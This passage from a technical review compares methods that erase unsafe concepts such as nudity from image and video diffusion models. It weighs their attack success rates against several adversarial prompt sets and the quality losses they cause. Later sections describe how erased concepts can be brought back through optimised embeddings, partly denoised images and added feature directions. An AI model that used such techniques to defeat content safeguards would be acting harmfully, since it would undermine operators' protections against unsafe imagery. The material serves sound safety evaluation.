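Random rotations account for about 90% of the reduction for Van Gogh and over 70% for Pikachu, so much of the benefit for these concepts comes from disturbing the attention in any way. The learned directions matter most for nudity on Unsafe-1K, where random rotations did little. However, Yang and colleagues also drew their training prompts from Unsafe-1K, which may inflate the result. I2P is a more independent but less demanding test. On its 854 prompts, the method reduced the number of images with nudity from about 88 to 60, while EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method designed for FLUX, left about 64.

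The size of the subspace also affects the results. With two directions, 34.0% of Unsafe-1K prompts still produced nudity. With ten, 21.6% did, but the rate on I2P rose to 11.1%, slightly above the unaltered model's. The same rotations also worked on FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of the model, where they lowered the rate on Unsafe-1K from 41.9% to 23.6%. Rotations trained for that version lowered it to 14.6%.

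### SAFREE on newer image models

SAFREE's projection works on the output of a text encoder, so it can be used with a U-Net or a transformer. Yoon and colleagues tested it on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD-v3), again reporting ASR in percent.

| Model | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 70.9 | 53.2 | 50.1 | 34.5 | 27.82 | 0.705 |
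| SDXL + SAFREE | 28.5 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 24.6 | 27.84 | 0.697 |
| SD-v3 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 52.8 | 59.8 | 31.80 | 0.884 |
| SD-v3 + SAFREE | 27.1 | 43.0 | 16.5 | 30.2 | 31.55 | 0.872 |

On average, SAFREE cut ASR by 52% on SDXL and 53% on SD-v3. Yoon and colleagues report reductions of 48% and 47%, but those figures match the share of the original ASR that remained, so they seem to have understated the result.

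SAFREE removed 86% of the successful Ring-A-Bell attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 33% on SD-v3. For MMA-Diffusion attacks, the share rose from 39% on v1.4 to 69% on SD-v3. Attackers tuned many of these prompts against older Stable Diffusion models, which probably helps explain why the newer models resist them better even without SAFREE. New attacks aimed at SD-v3 and its text encoders would be a harder test.

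### SAFREE on video

For video, Yoon and colleagues used ZeroScope, which has a U-Net, and CogVideoX-5B, which has a transformer. They took 296 prompts in five categories from SafeSora, a collection of prompts for testing video safety. GPT-4o looked at 16 frames from each video and judged whether it was safe. The table gives the percentage judged unsafe. The paper doesn't report the number of prompts in each category, so the table uses inferred counts that reproduce the paper's percentages and add up to 296.

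| Category | Prompts | ZeroScope | + SAFREE | CogVideoX-5B | + SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 166 | 71.68 | 50.60 | 80.12 | 59.03 |
| Terrorism | 25 | 76.00 | 52.00 | 76.00 | 56.00 |
| Racism | 45 | 73.33 | 57.77 | 73.33 | 64.44 |
| Sexual content | 33 | 51.51 | 18.18 | 75.75 | 30.30 |
| Animal abuse | 27 | 66.66 | 37.03 | 92.59 | 48.14 |

Sexual content fell the most, from 17 videos to 6 on ZeroScope and from 25 to 10 on CogVideoX. These are large drops even for 33 prompts. Racism on CogVideoX fell much less, from 33 unsafe videos to 29. A list of keywords can describe nudity fairly well, but a racist video may depend on how several ordinary things appear together. More than half of the violent prompts still produced unsafe videos on both models.

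Yoon and colleagues report no score for video quality, so blurred or incoherent videos may account for some of the successes.

### Did the Fourier step contribute?

It is unclear from the paper whether the Fourier step ran in these tests. Yoon and colleagues credit the token projection and the rule that sets the number of filtered steps for SAFREE's ability to transfer to other models. But they write in an appendix that SAFREE also "re-attends latent space in T2I/T2V models" (text-to-image and text-to-video). Their only test with the Fourier step switched off used Stable Diffusion v1.4.

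The third-party version from eval-learn uses a FreeU-style filter that could run on SDXL and perhaps ZeroScope but would need changes to run on SD-v3 or CogVideoX, so it doesn't resolve the question either.

Even if the frequency-filtering step was active, it was probably not the main cause of the gains. On Stable Diffusion v1.4 it accounted for at most about 8 percentage points, while sexual content fell by 33 points on ZeroScope and 45 on CogVideoX. The video results are evidence that projecting prompt embeddings works beyond images, but they don't show that frequency filtering helps.

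### Later tests of SAFREE on video models

Three papers from 2026 used SAFREE as a baseline for new methods of removing concepts from video: *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues), *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang), whose method is called CLEAR, and *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues). All three checked for nudity with NudeNet. *CleanVideo* counted videos with at least one nude frame, while the other two measured the rate of nudity over individual frames.

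| Test | Model | Unaltered | SAFREE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B | 20.3% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | CogVideoX-5B | 20.4% | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | HunyuanVideo | 26.8% | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B | 56.1% | 35.2% | 14.6% |
| Xie and colleagues | Wan2.2-5B | 67.3% | 48.7% | 11.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | CogVideoX-5B | 28.3% | 5.8% | 2.6% |
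| Wang and colleagues | HunyuanVideo | 68.1% | 46.4% | 7.1% |

SAFREE does well on CogVideoX-5B, the model that Yoon and colleagues used, and much less well on the other models. It can also fail on adversarial prompts. Wang and colleagues found that on HunyuanVideo it raised the nudity rate for the K16 version of Ring-A-Bell from 22.0% to 36.1%.

The papers disagree sharply about SAFREE's side effects. VBench, a suite of automatic tests for video, includes a score for whether requested objects appear. On CogVideoX-5B, Wang and colleagues found that SAFREE lowered this score from 79.9 to 45.2, while Liao and colleagues found a drop from 92.4 to only 87.5. Liao and colleagues also measured a larger slowdown, with SAFREE increasing the running time of a job from 43 to 64 minutes. Wang and colleagues measured an increase of 3% per frame.

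Two teams running the same program would be unlikely to get such different delays. Liao and colleagues describe SAFREE as suppressing activations in attention layers, which differs from Yoon and colleagues' definition. Wang and colleagues describe it as projecting text embeddings. Neither description includes the Fourier step, so these comparisons don't show how a complete version of SAFREE would perform on video.

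### Which layers to change

Xie and colleagues argue that each concept separates best from everything else at a particular depth. They tested blocks of the text encoder, T5, not of the video transformer. Using a search, they chose block 2 for springer dogs, block 6 for parachutes and block 18 for nudity. Their method, CLEAR, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. CLEAR compares prompts with and without the concept to find the features specific to it, then subtracts them.

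The evidence for a single best depth at which to intervene is mixed. Intervening at block 12, found by manual search, removed springer dogs completely, while the automatically chosen block 2 left them in 4.8% of frames. For nudity, intervening at earlier blocks removed more of it, but only because it removed more of everything in the video. At blocks 2 to 16, nudity remained in 1.5–11.2% of frames, and the score for matching the prompt fell from 23.1 to between 5 and 11. At blocks 18 to 22, nudity remained in 13–33% of frames, and the score fell to between 16 and 20.

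A simple classifier also recognised nudity more accurately towards the end of the encoder, where its error fell from about 4.5% to 0.4%. SAFREE and CURE already work on the encoder's final output, so they act close to where nudity is easiest to separate. Depth may matter more for other concepts.

### Where and when to act

A video adds the problem that a concept may occupy a small area and move between frames. Liao and colleagues handle this with gates that control a change to the transformer's activations h:

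h′ = h + Rᵀ(g ⊙ (Ah + b − Rh))

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions, four for CogVideoX-2B. Rh gives the activation's coordinates along them, and Ah + b gives learned target coordinates for a harmless substitute, such as a clothed person. The gate g, between 0 and 1, sets how far the coordinates move toward their targets. If a coordinate is 2.0, its target is 0.5 and the gate is 0.6, the new value is 2.0 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.1. Liao and colleagues use singular value decomposition in their theoretical argument that a concept occupies few directions, but CleanVideo learns a replacement instead of deleting those directions.

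Each gate is the product of three factors, which depend on the activation, the denoising step and the prompt, so a low value for any one of them prevents most of the change. Without the gates, the nudity rate on HunyuanVideo was 14.2% instead of 7.5%. The factor that locates the concept in the picture mattered most for nudity and chainsaws, while the prompt factor mattered most for Van Gogh's style.

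A Fourier mask offers no comparable control over location, because every coefficient describes a pattern across the whole frame. Weakening one changes the figure and the background together. An operator could use a spatial mask to combine the filtered and original feature maps, but would first need to locate the concept.

CleanVideo's factor for the denoising step rises sharply late in the process, whereas TASN found that early suppression had most of the effect on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The two results are not directly comparable, because TASN tracks how strongly the prompt affects the features, while CleanVideo's factor shows when a learned correction is most useful. Still, the difference is a good reason to take new measurements before applying a U-Net's schedule to a video transformer.

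Wang and colleagues locate the concept with a sparse autoencoder and recalculate the concept's mask at every denoising step, because the features shift as the video forms. Inside the mask, they steer generation towards a safe prompt. They also tried subtracting the concept's features, which is closer to deleting singular directions. On HunyuanVideo, subtraction left a nudity rate of 51.3%, compared with 7.1% for the masked guidance. Perhaps other layers can rebuild a concept removed at one layer, which would also be a problem for a method that deletes singular directions at a single layer.

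### Flicker and temporal frequency

Removing a concept from each frame separately can make a video flicker. SAFREE's Fourier equation can cause this because it weakens a coefficient only if the filtered prompt makes it larger than the original prompt does. Suppose the original value is 7.9 in two neighbouring frames, while the filtered value is 8.0 in the first and 7.8 in the second. With a factor of 0.9, the first filtered value becomes 7.2 and the second stays at 7.8, so a drop of 0.2 between frames becomes a rise of 0.6. Deleting a fixed singular direction avoids this problem because the same edit applies to every frame.

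The published evidence on flicker is limited. CleanVideo left VBench's flicker score for CogVideoX-2B almost unchanged (0.9816, down from 0.9817), but Liao and colleagues measured this on harmless prompts, for which the gates stay nearly closed. The test therefore shows that the method leaves ordinary videos alone, but gives little evidence about flicker in videos from which it has removed something. In the tests on objects, CLEAR and SAFREE both kept motion smoothness within about 0.001 of the unaltered models' scores, even though SAFREE clearly lowered image quality, so the smoothness score may miss much of the degradation.

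EraseSAE includes a training loss that penalises changes in background features between consecutive frames. Adding this loss raised SSIM, a measure of similarity to the unaltered video, from 47.4 to 65.7 and slightly lowered the nudity rate. The gain in SSIM is encouraging, but SSIM compares each frame with its original, so it doesn't measure flicker directly.

Averages over frames can also hide brief failures, so Liao and colleagues counted a video as a failure if any sampled frame contained the removed object or style. On CogVideoX-2B, SAFREE failed for objects in 72% of videos, about the same as the unaltered model's 73%, while CleanVideo failed in 10%. These figures need some caution because, for styles on the same model, CleanVideo failed in 6% of videos under this strict rule but in 36.4% of frames in the main test. The two tests must have used different videos or detection settings,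 since the strict rule could not otherwise give the lower rate.

Video also has a temporal spectrum, which images lack. A Fourier transform along the time axis separates what stays still from what changes quickly, and flicker would appear at high frequencies. CleanVideo, CLEAR and EraseSAE do not filter temporal frequencies. Such a filter would probably be a poor way to find nudity, because a motionless figure and a motionless background both lie at the lowest temporal frequency. It might be more useful for reducing flicker after another method has removed the concept, or for removing concepts that are movements.

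## Judging safety gains against lost image quality

The ASR and quality scores in the preceding sections come from many papers, which often report different scores for the same method. With SLD-Strong, 86% of P4D prompts still produced nudity in tests by Yoon and colleagues, but only 12% did in tests by Bae and colleagues. SAFREE's rate was 38% in both papers, so it looks much safer than SLD-Strong in the first and much less safe in the second.

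### The same baselines in four papers

The table compares results for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, as percentages. Three of the papers report attack success rate (ASR). *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) to judge the images, and the paper's column gives the share labelled a full violation.

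| Method | P4D: Yoon and colleagues | P4D: Das Biswas and colleagues | P4D: Bae and colleagues | P4D: Kil and colleagues | I2P: Yoon and colleagues | I2P: Das Biswas and colleagues | I2P: Bae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 98.7 | 98.7 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 25.0 |
| SLD-Medium | 93.4 | 93.4 | 43.9 | 66.9 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| SLD-Strong | 86.1 | 81.4 | 11.7 | 40.4 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 2.3 |
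| SAFREE | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 21.2 | 3.4 | 27.2 | 6.3 |
| UCE | 66.7 | 66.7 | 38.1 | 65.6 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| RECE | 38.1 | 38.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| ESD | 75.0 | 75.0 | 50.2 | 31.1 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| MACE | 14.6 | 14.2 | 68.3 | – | 2.3 | 2.3 | 25.6 |

MACE is the safest method in the first two P4D columns, but it had almost no effect in the tests by Bae and colleagues. SAFREE's I2P rate of 27.2% in the CURE paper is even stranger, because it would mean that SAFREE makes nudity more likely than the unaltered model does. In the same paper, SAFREE reduced the number of exposed body parts on I2P from 646 to 400, which is hard to reconcile with a higher ASR. The 3.4% in the SAFREE paper at least agrees with that paper's text, which puts SAFREE 47% below the next-best training-free method.

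### Where the differences come from

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the prompt sets. Kil and colleagues used 151 P4D prompts, and the rates that Yoon and colleagues report for the unaltered model, SAFREE and SLD match whole numbers of images out of 151. The P4D rates from Bae and colleagues match whole numbers out of 205, and their I2P rates match whole numbers out of 943, about a fifth of the full I2P set of 4,703. The 17.8% that Yoon and colleagues report for I2P probably doesn't cover the full set either. The CURE paper reports 646 exposed body parts across the full set, so at most 13.7% of the images could have contained one. A rate of 17.8% would require a selection of riskier prompts or a more sensitive detector.

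The SAFREE paper and the one by Bae and colleagues must also have used different detection and generation settings. For MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk, the rates in both papers are consistent with 1,000 and 142 prompts, respectively. Yet the unaltered model's rates are 95.7% and 69.7% in the SAFREE paper, and 68.1% and 50.7% in the other. Bae and colleagues used a NudeNet threshold of 0.6, while the SAFREE paper refers to an earlier paper's procedure. A different sampler, number of steps or set of random seeds could also change the rates, and the published numbers don't separate these causes.

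A stricter detector can't easily explain the reversal between SLD-Strong and SAFREE, though. On MMA-Diffusion, SLD-Strong scores 92.0% in one paper and 7.7% in the other. The detector would have had to reject nearly all of SLD-Strong's nude images while still accepting most of the unaltered model's. The two teams more likely ran SLD with different settings or code. Kil and colleagues also found SLD-Strong less safe than SAFREE on all four of their prompt sets, so the result from Bae and colleagues looks like the exception. Bae and colleagues had no obvious reason to favor SLD-Strong, which beat their own method, Spectral Nullification, on every set.

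Bae and colleagues measured 50.7% on UnlearnDiffAtk both with and without MACE, and their results on P4D differed by only three images. The most likely explanation is a faulty test. The team may have loaded a version of MACE trained to remove something else. MACE does work under ordinary prompts, as it removed most nudity in Han and colleagues' tests of DuMo.

Some of the matching results in the table are not independent. The CURE and SAFREE papers both report ASR for the unaltered model and eleven removal methods, and 48 of the 60 figures they have in common are identical to three decimal places. Das Biswas and colleagues almost certainly copied these for the CURE paper. Some of the other twelve look like copying errors, such as 0.239 for 0.329. The SAFREE paper may contain copied figures too, since its P4D rates for ESD, UCE and RECE don't correspond to a whole number of successful attacks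 out of 151. CURE's own results came from new runs, so the comparison mixes two sets of test conditions. This is another reason to take seriously the much weaker results that Moon and colleagues got for CURE.

### Images that pass because they show nothing

Kil and colleagues had their judge label images as safe, partial violation, full violation or not relevant, to separate safe images from ruined ones. The "not relevant" label covers images that no longer show what the prompt requested, for example because no recognisable person remains.

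RECE in particular looks less effective when irrelevant images are counted. On Ring-A-Bell, none of its images was a full violation, but 45.6% were not relevant. The other 54.4% were safe or partial violations, compared with 45.6% for the unaltered model. SAFREE left more full violations (11.4%) but far fewer irrelevant images (5.1%).

In the tests by Bae and colleagues, RECE had a much lower ASR on Ring-A-Bell than Spectral Nullification. If nearly half of RECE's images were useless there as well, much of that advantage has little value. Spectral Nullification could have the same problem, since its nudity prompts sometimes produced empty scenes, but Kil and colleagues did not test it.

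The judge also mislabels some images. On a sample labelled by twenty people, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time for sexual content but only 70% for harassment. Kil and colleagues also count partial violations as safe in their summary score, so an operator with stricter rules would need to recalculate it.

### Five values of FID for one method

Quality scores vary between papers at least as much as ASR. SAFREE has five quite different values of FID on COCO captions, including two from papers discussed further below:

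| Source | Comparison images | Unaltered model | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Unaltered model's, 1,000 samples | – | 36.35 |
| Das Biswas and colleagues | Unaltered model's, COCO-30k captions | – | 4.05 |
| Kil and colleagues | Unaltered model's | – | 8.96 |
| CALM paper | Probably photographs, 10,000 samples | 24.53 | 26.44 |
| Compositional study | Probably photographs, 10,000 samples | 17.87 | 18.19 |

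The gap between 36.35 and 4.05 probably comes mostly from sample size. Even two batches of 1,000 images from the same model would have an FID well above zero. When the reference is a set of photographs, most of the score measures how much the unaltered model's images differ from photographs, and only the small increase over the unaltered model's score is due to SAFREE.

Rankings by FID also differ between papers. Yoon and colleagues place SAFREE between UCE and RECE. In the CURE paper, it is further from the unaltered model than both, while Kil and colleagues found it closer than both. An FID is useful for comparing versions of a method within one experiment, but it means little outside that experiment.

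### Damage that CLIP score and FID miss

A removal method can leave images sharp and roughly on topic while making the model worse at following instructions. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog". Several models altered to remove nudity left out one of the objects or gave it the other's colour. An image with a brown banana still matches most of the prompt, so its CLIP score may hardly change.

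The team removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 17 methods and tested the resulting models on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that checks the colours, textures, positions and numbers of objects. They also rewrote 200 I2P prompts to remove the nudity, for instance changing "a naked man" to "a man", and used a question-answering model to check whether the images matched the rewritten prompts.

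| Method | FID | CLIP score | Position | Colour | Rewritten I2P prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 17.87 | 24.7 | 0.117 | 0.357 | 0.273 |
| UCE | 18.24 | 24.1 | 0.092 | 0.351 | 0.268 |
| RECE | 17.78 | 23.4 | 0.085 | 0.314 | 0.240 |
| SAFREE | 18.19 | 23.3 | 0.080 | 0.325 | 0.240 |
| ESD | 17.96 | 22.1 | 0.086 | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| MACE | 18.82 | 22.8 | 0.056 | 0.263 | 0.173 |

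With SAFREE, FID rose by 2% while the position score fell by 31%. RECE's FID was slightly better than the unaltered model's, but its position score fell by 28%. The absolute losses are small because the unaltered model is already poor at placing objects, with a score of 0.117. The results also have no error bars, but 16 of the 17 methods lowered the position score, which is very unlikely to be chance. Other abilities held up better, and the score for shapes rose with most methods.

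SAFREE's loss could easily come from its projection of the prompt. Its Fourier step is another possible cause, since low frequencies carry layout, but position scores also fell by 22–28% for UCE, RECE and ESD, which have no such step.

Komaei Koma and colleagues did not test CURE, DuMo, Spectral Nullification or its timed version, TASN. This omission matters most for TASN, because its strong early suppression could change an image's layout without lowering the CLIP score.

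### Harmless prompts close to the concept

Everyday COCO captions are an easy test because most have nothing to do with nudity or violence. Mistakes are more likely on prompts about medical emergencies, historical conflicts or combat sports. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, trained a simple classifier to separate the text embeddings of unsafe phrases from those of ordinary ones. The classifier recognised 94.5% of new unsafe phrases, but it also flagged 27.0% of harmless phrases on subjects like these, compared with 3.4% of other harmless phrases.

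They then projected unsafe directions out of the embeddings, much as SAFREE does. Harmless phrases about subjects close to the unsafe ones changed more than other harmless phrases, and the damage grew as the projection removed more directions. Removing fewer directions does not easily fix this, because a projection built from six categories of unsafe content covered the seventh poorly.

Park and colleagues conclude that unsafe content is too varied for a single subspace. They measured an "effective rank", roughly the number of directions that matter, of 187 for all seven categories together. But they used only 210 phrases, 30 per category, so the number partly reflects how many different phrases they chose. A single category had an effective rank of about 22, which suggests that removing only nudity is easier than removing everything unsafe. These are measurements of embeddings, and changing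 an embedding doesn't always visibly change the image.

### Gone, or only avoided?

A model that no longer draws a concept when prompted may still be able to draw it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish avoidance, where the prompt no longer leads to the concept, from removal, where the model has become unlikely to produce it by any route. They applied several erasure methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4, then tried to bring back ten kinds of object and three artistic styles.

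The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognised the removed concept. Searched inputs are text embeddings optimised to bring the concept back. For the partial images, the unaltered model ran the first tenth of the denoising steps and the altered model ran the rest. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still generate. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them.

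| Method | Ordinary prompts | Searched inputs | Partial images | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

All five methods look successful on ordinary prompts. UCE, RECE and ESD mostly steer the model away from the concept, while STEREO and gradient ascent remove it more thoroughly but do much more harm to everything else the model generates. Even with STEREO, the rate at which the concept appeared rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unaltered model ran the first fifth of the denoising steps.

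Lu and colleagues tested no spectral method. CURE and Spectral Nullification probably also cause avoidance because, like UCE and RECE, they edit only the layers through which the prompt enters. They don't change the parts of the network that draw a body from a coarse outline. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in ESD and UCE when generation starts from an existing image of the concept. When testers had full access to the altered model and used an empty prompt, the concept reappeared more than 90% of the time. Some of this is expected because the starting point already contains the concept, but the situation is realistic for image-editing software.

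Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to a concept in the original model but respond less after the concept is removed. They then added a fixed direction built from these features to the altered model's activations and checked whether the concept returned. As a control, they added directions built from random features.

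By their criterion, the concept returned in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and removal method. It returned in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects and nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving styles and copyrighted characters and logos. After UCE removed nudity, a detector found it again in 59% of test images, compared with 5% for random features.

The total of 40 is probably too high, because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the audit on the same test scenes and counted a combination if either succeeded. One version recovered 22 combinations and the other 37. In a new test on cats removed with UCE, using a procedure fixed beforehand, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. That difference is below the 20 points they had required in the main experiment.

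The result is also hard to interpret because the added direction comes from the original model and carries information about the concept. It could even produce the concept from prompts that didn't mention it. Recovering a cat therefore shows that the altered model can still turn a "cat" signal into a picture of a cat, but not that it kept such a signal of its own. A failed recovery also proves little, because another direction might have worked. For several painters' styles, a cruder direction made from average activations did better than the selected features.

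How much this matters depends on who can access the model. If users of a website can only type prompts, robust avoidance may be enough. If the weights are published, users can leave out safeguards such as SAFREE, so *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the weights themselves. It does not try to defend against attackers who retrain the model, since retraining could bring the concept back anyway.

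### Recent methods without a spectral step

Two of the 2026 papers also propose removal methods that use neither Fourier filtering nor singular directions. EBSG, by Kil and colleagues, checks during generation whether the image is moving towards an unsafe concept and, if so, steers only the affected regions towards a safe substitute, such as a clothed person. CALM, by Park and colleagues, moves individual words of the prompt towards matched harmless phrases and corrects the guidance during the first 30% of the steps.

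No published test directly compares either method with CURE or Spectral Nullification. But all four papers include SAFREE, so one can express each method's ASR as a percentage of SAFREE's in the same paper. The table uses full violations for EBSG.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 11% | 29% | 28% | 100% |
| Spectral Nullification | 63–67% | 59% | 48% | 57% |
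| CALM | 27% | 30% | – | 62% |
| EBSG | 22% | 76% | 12% | 29% |

This is a rough guide at best, because SAFREE's results vary from paper to paper. CURE's row is the least reliable because its SAFREE figures are copied. TASN would have 28% on P4D and 41% on MMA-Diffusion using the SAFREE results of Bae and colleagues. Neither group of methods is consistently ahead, but EBSG and CALM have better evidence on image quality. Both have lower FIDs than SAFREE in their own papers, and at most 1.4% of EBSG's images were irrelevant on any of the four nudity sets.

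Park and colleagues also tested newer models. On FLUX.1, CALM lowered ASR on Ring-A-Bell from 73.4% to 43.0%. SAFREE lowered it only to 72.2%, a difference of one image if the set had 79 prompts, and reduced the CLIP score from 31.1 to 26.1. Park and colleagues adapted SAFREE to FLUX themselves, so a better adaptation may exist. Their version of SAFREE worked well on SDXL, where it lowered ASR from 69.6% to 30.4%. The singular-direction methods have no comparable results on a transformer.

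### A minimal evaluation

Someone deciding whether to use a spectral method needs to know how much the spectral step improves safety and how much it reduces image quality. The following procedure would measure both for one concept and one model.

1. Generate images with the unaltered model, the complete method, and the method with only its spectral step switched off. Use the same prompts, seeds, sampler and guidance for all three. Add a control that applies the same weakening to the opposite frequency band or to an equal number of randomly chosen singular components. If the control works as well as the real method, the choice of band or direction isn't what matters.

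2. Use enough images. The largest gain from SAFREE's Fourier step was about 8 percentage points. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 640 images per version if one compares the two rates as separate samples. Pairing images by prompt and seed can reduce the number. If the step changes 20 results out of 151, making 16 images safe and 4 unsafe, the imbalance would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

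3. Test each method at several strengths and compare quality at equal ASR. A single setting can't show whether a method with a higher ASR and better images is really worse or just gentler.

4. Run at least two kinds of detector, such as NudeNet at several thresholds and a vision-language model with a "not relevant" option. Report the unaltered model's result with each, and give counts as well as percentages. If the ranking of two methods depends on the threshold, treat them as equal.

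5. Test harmless prompts close to the concept. For nudity these might include swimwear, breastfeeding, classical sculpture and medical examinations, along with unsafe prompts rewritten to remove the nudity. Add a set that specifies colours, counts and positions. FID needs a baseline, which can be the score between two batches from the unaltered model with different seeds.

6. If users will be able to download the model or edit their own pictures with it, check whether the concept returns from partly finished images and from inputs other than text. For a text-only service this is less urgent.

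7. Ask several people to rate a random sample from every version, mixed together and unlabelled. They should judge separately whether the image shows the unwanted concept and whether it shows the rest of what the prompt requested. Shi and colleagues used human raters in this way for one sample of recovered cats, and 10 of 20 images had both a recognisable cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control. The sample should include extra images on which the detectors disagree, counted separately so that they don't distort the overall rates.
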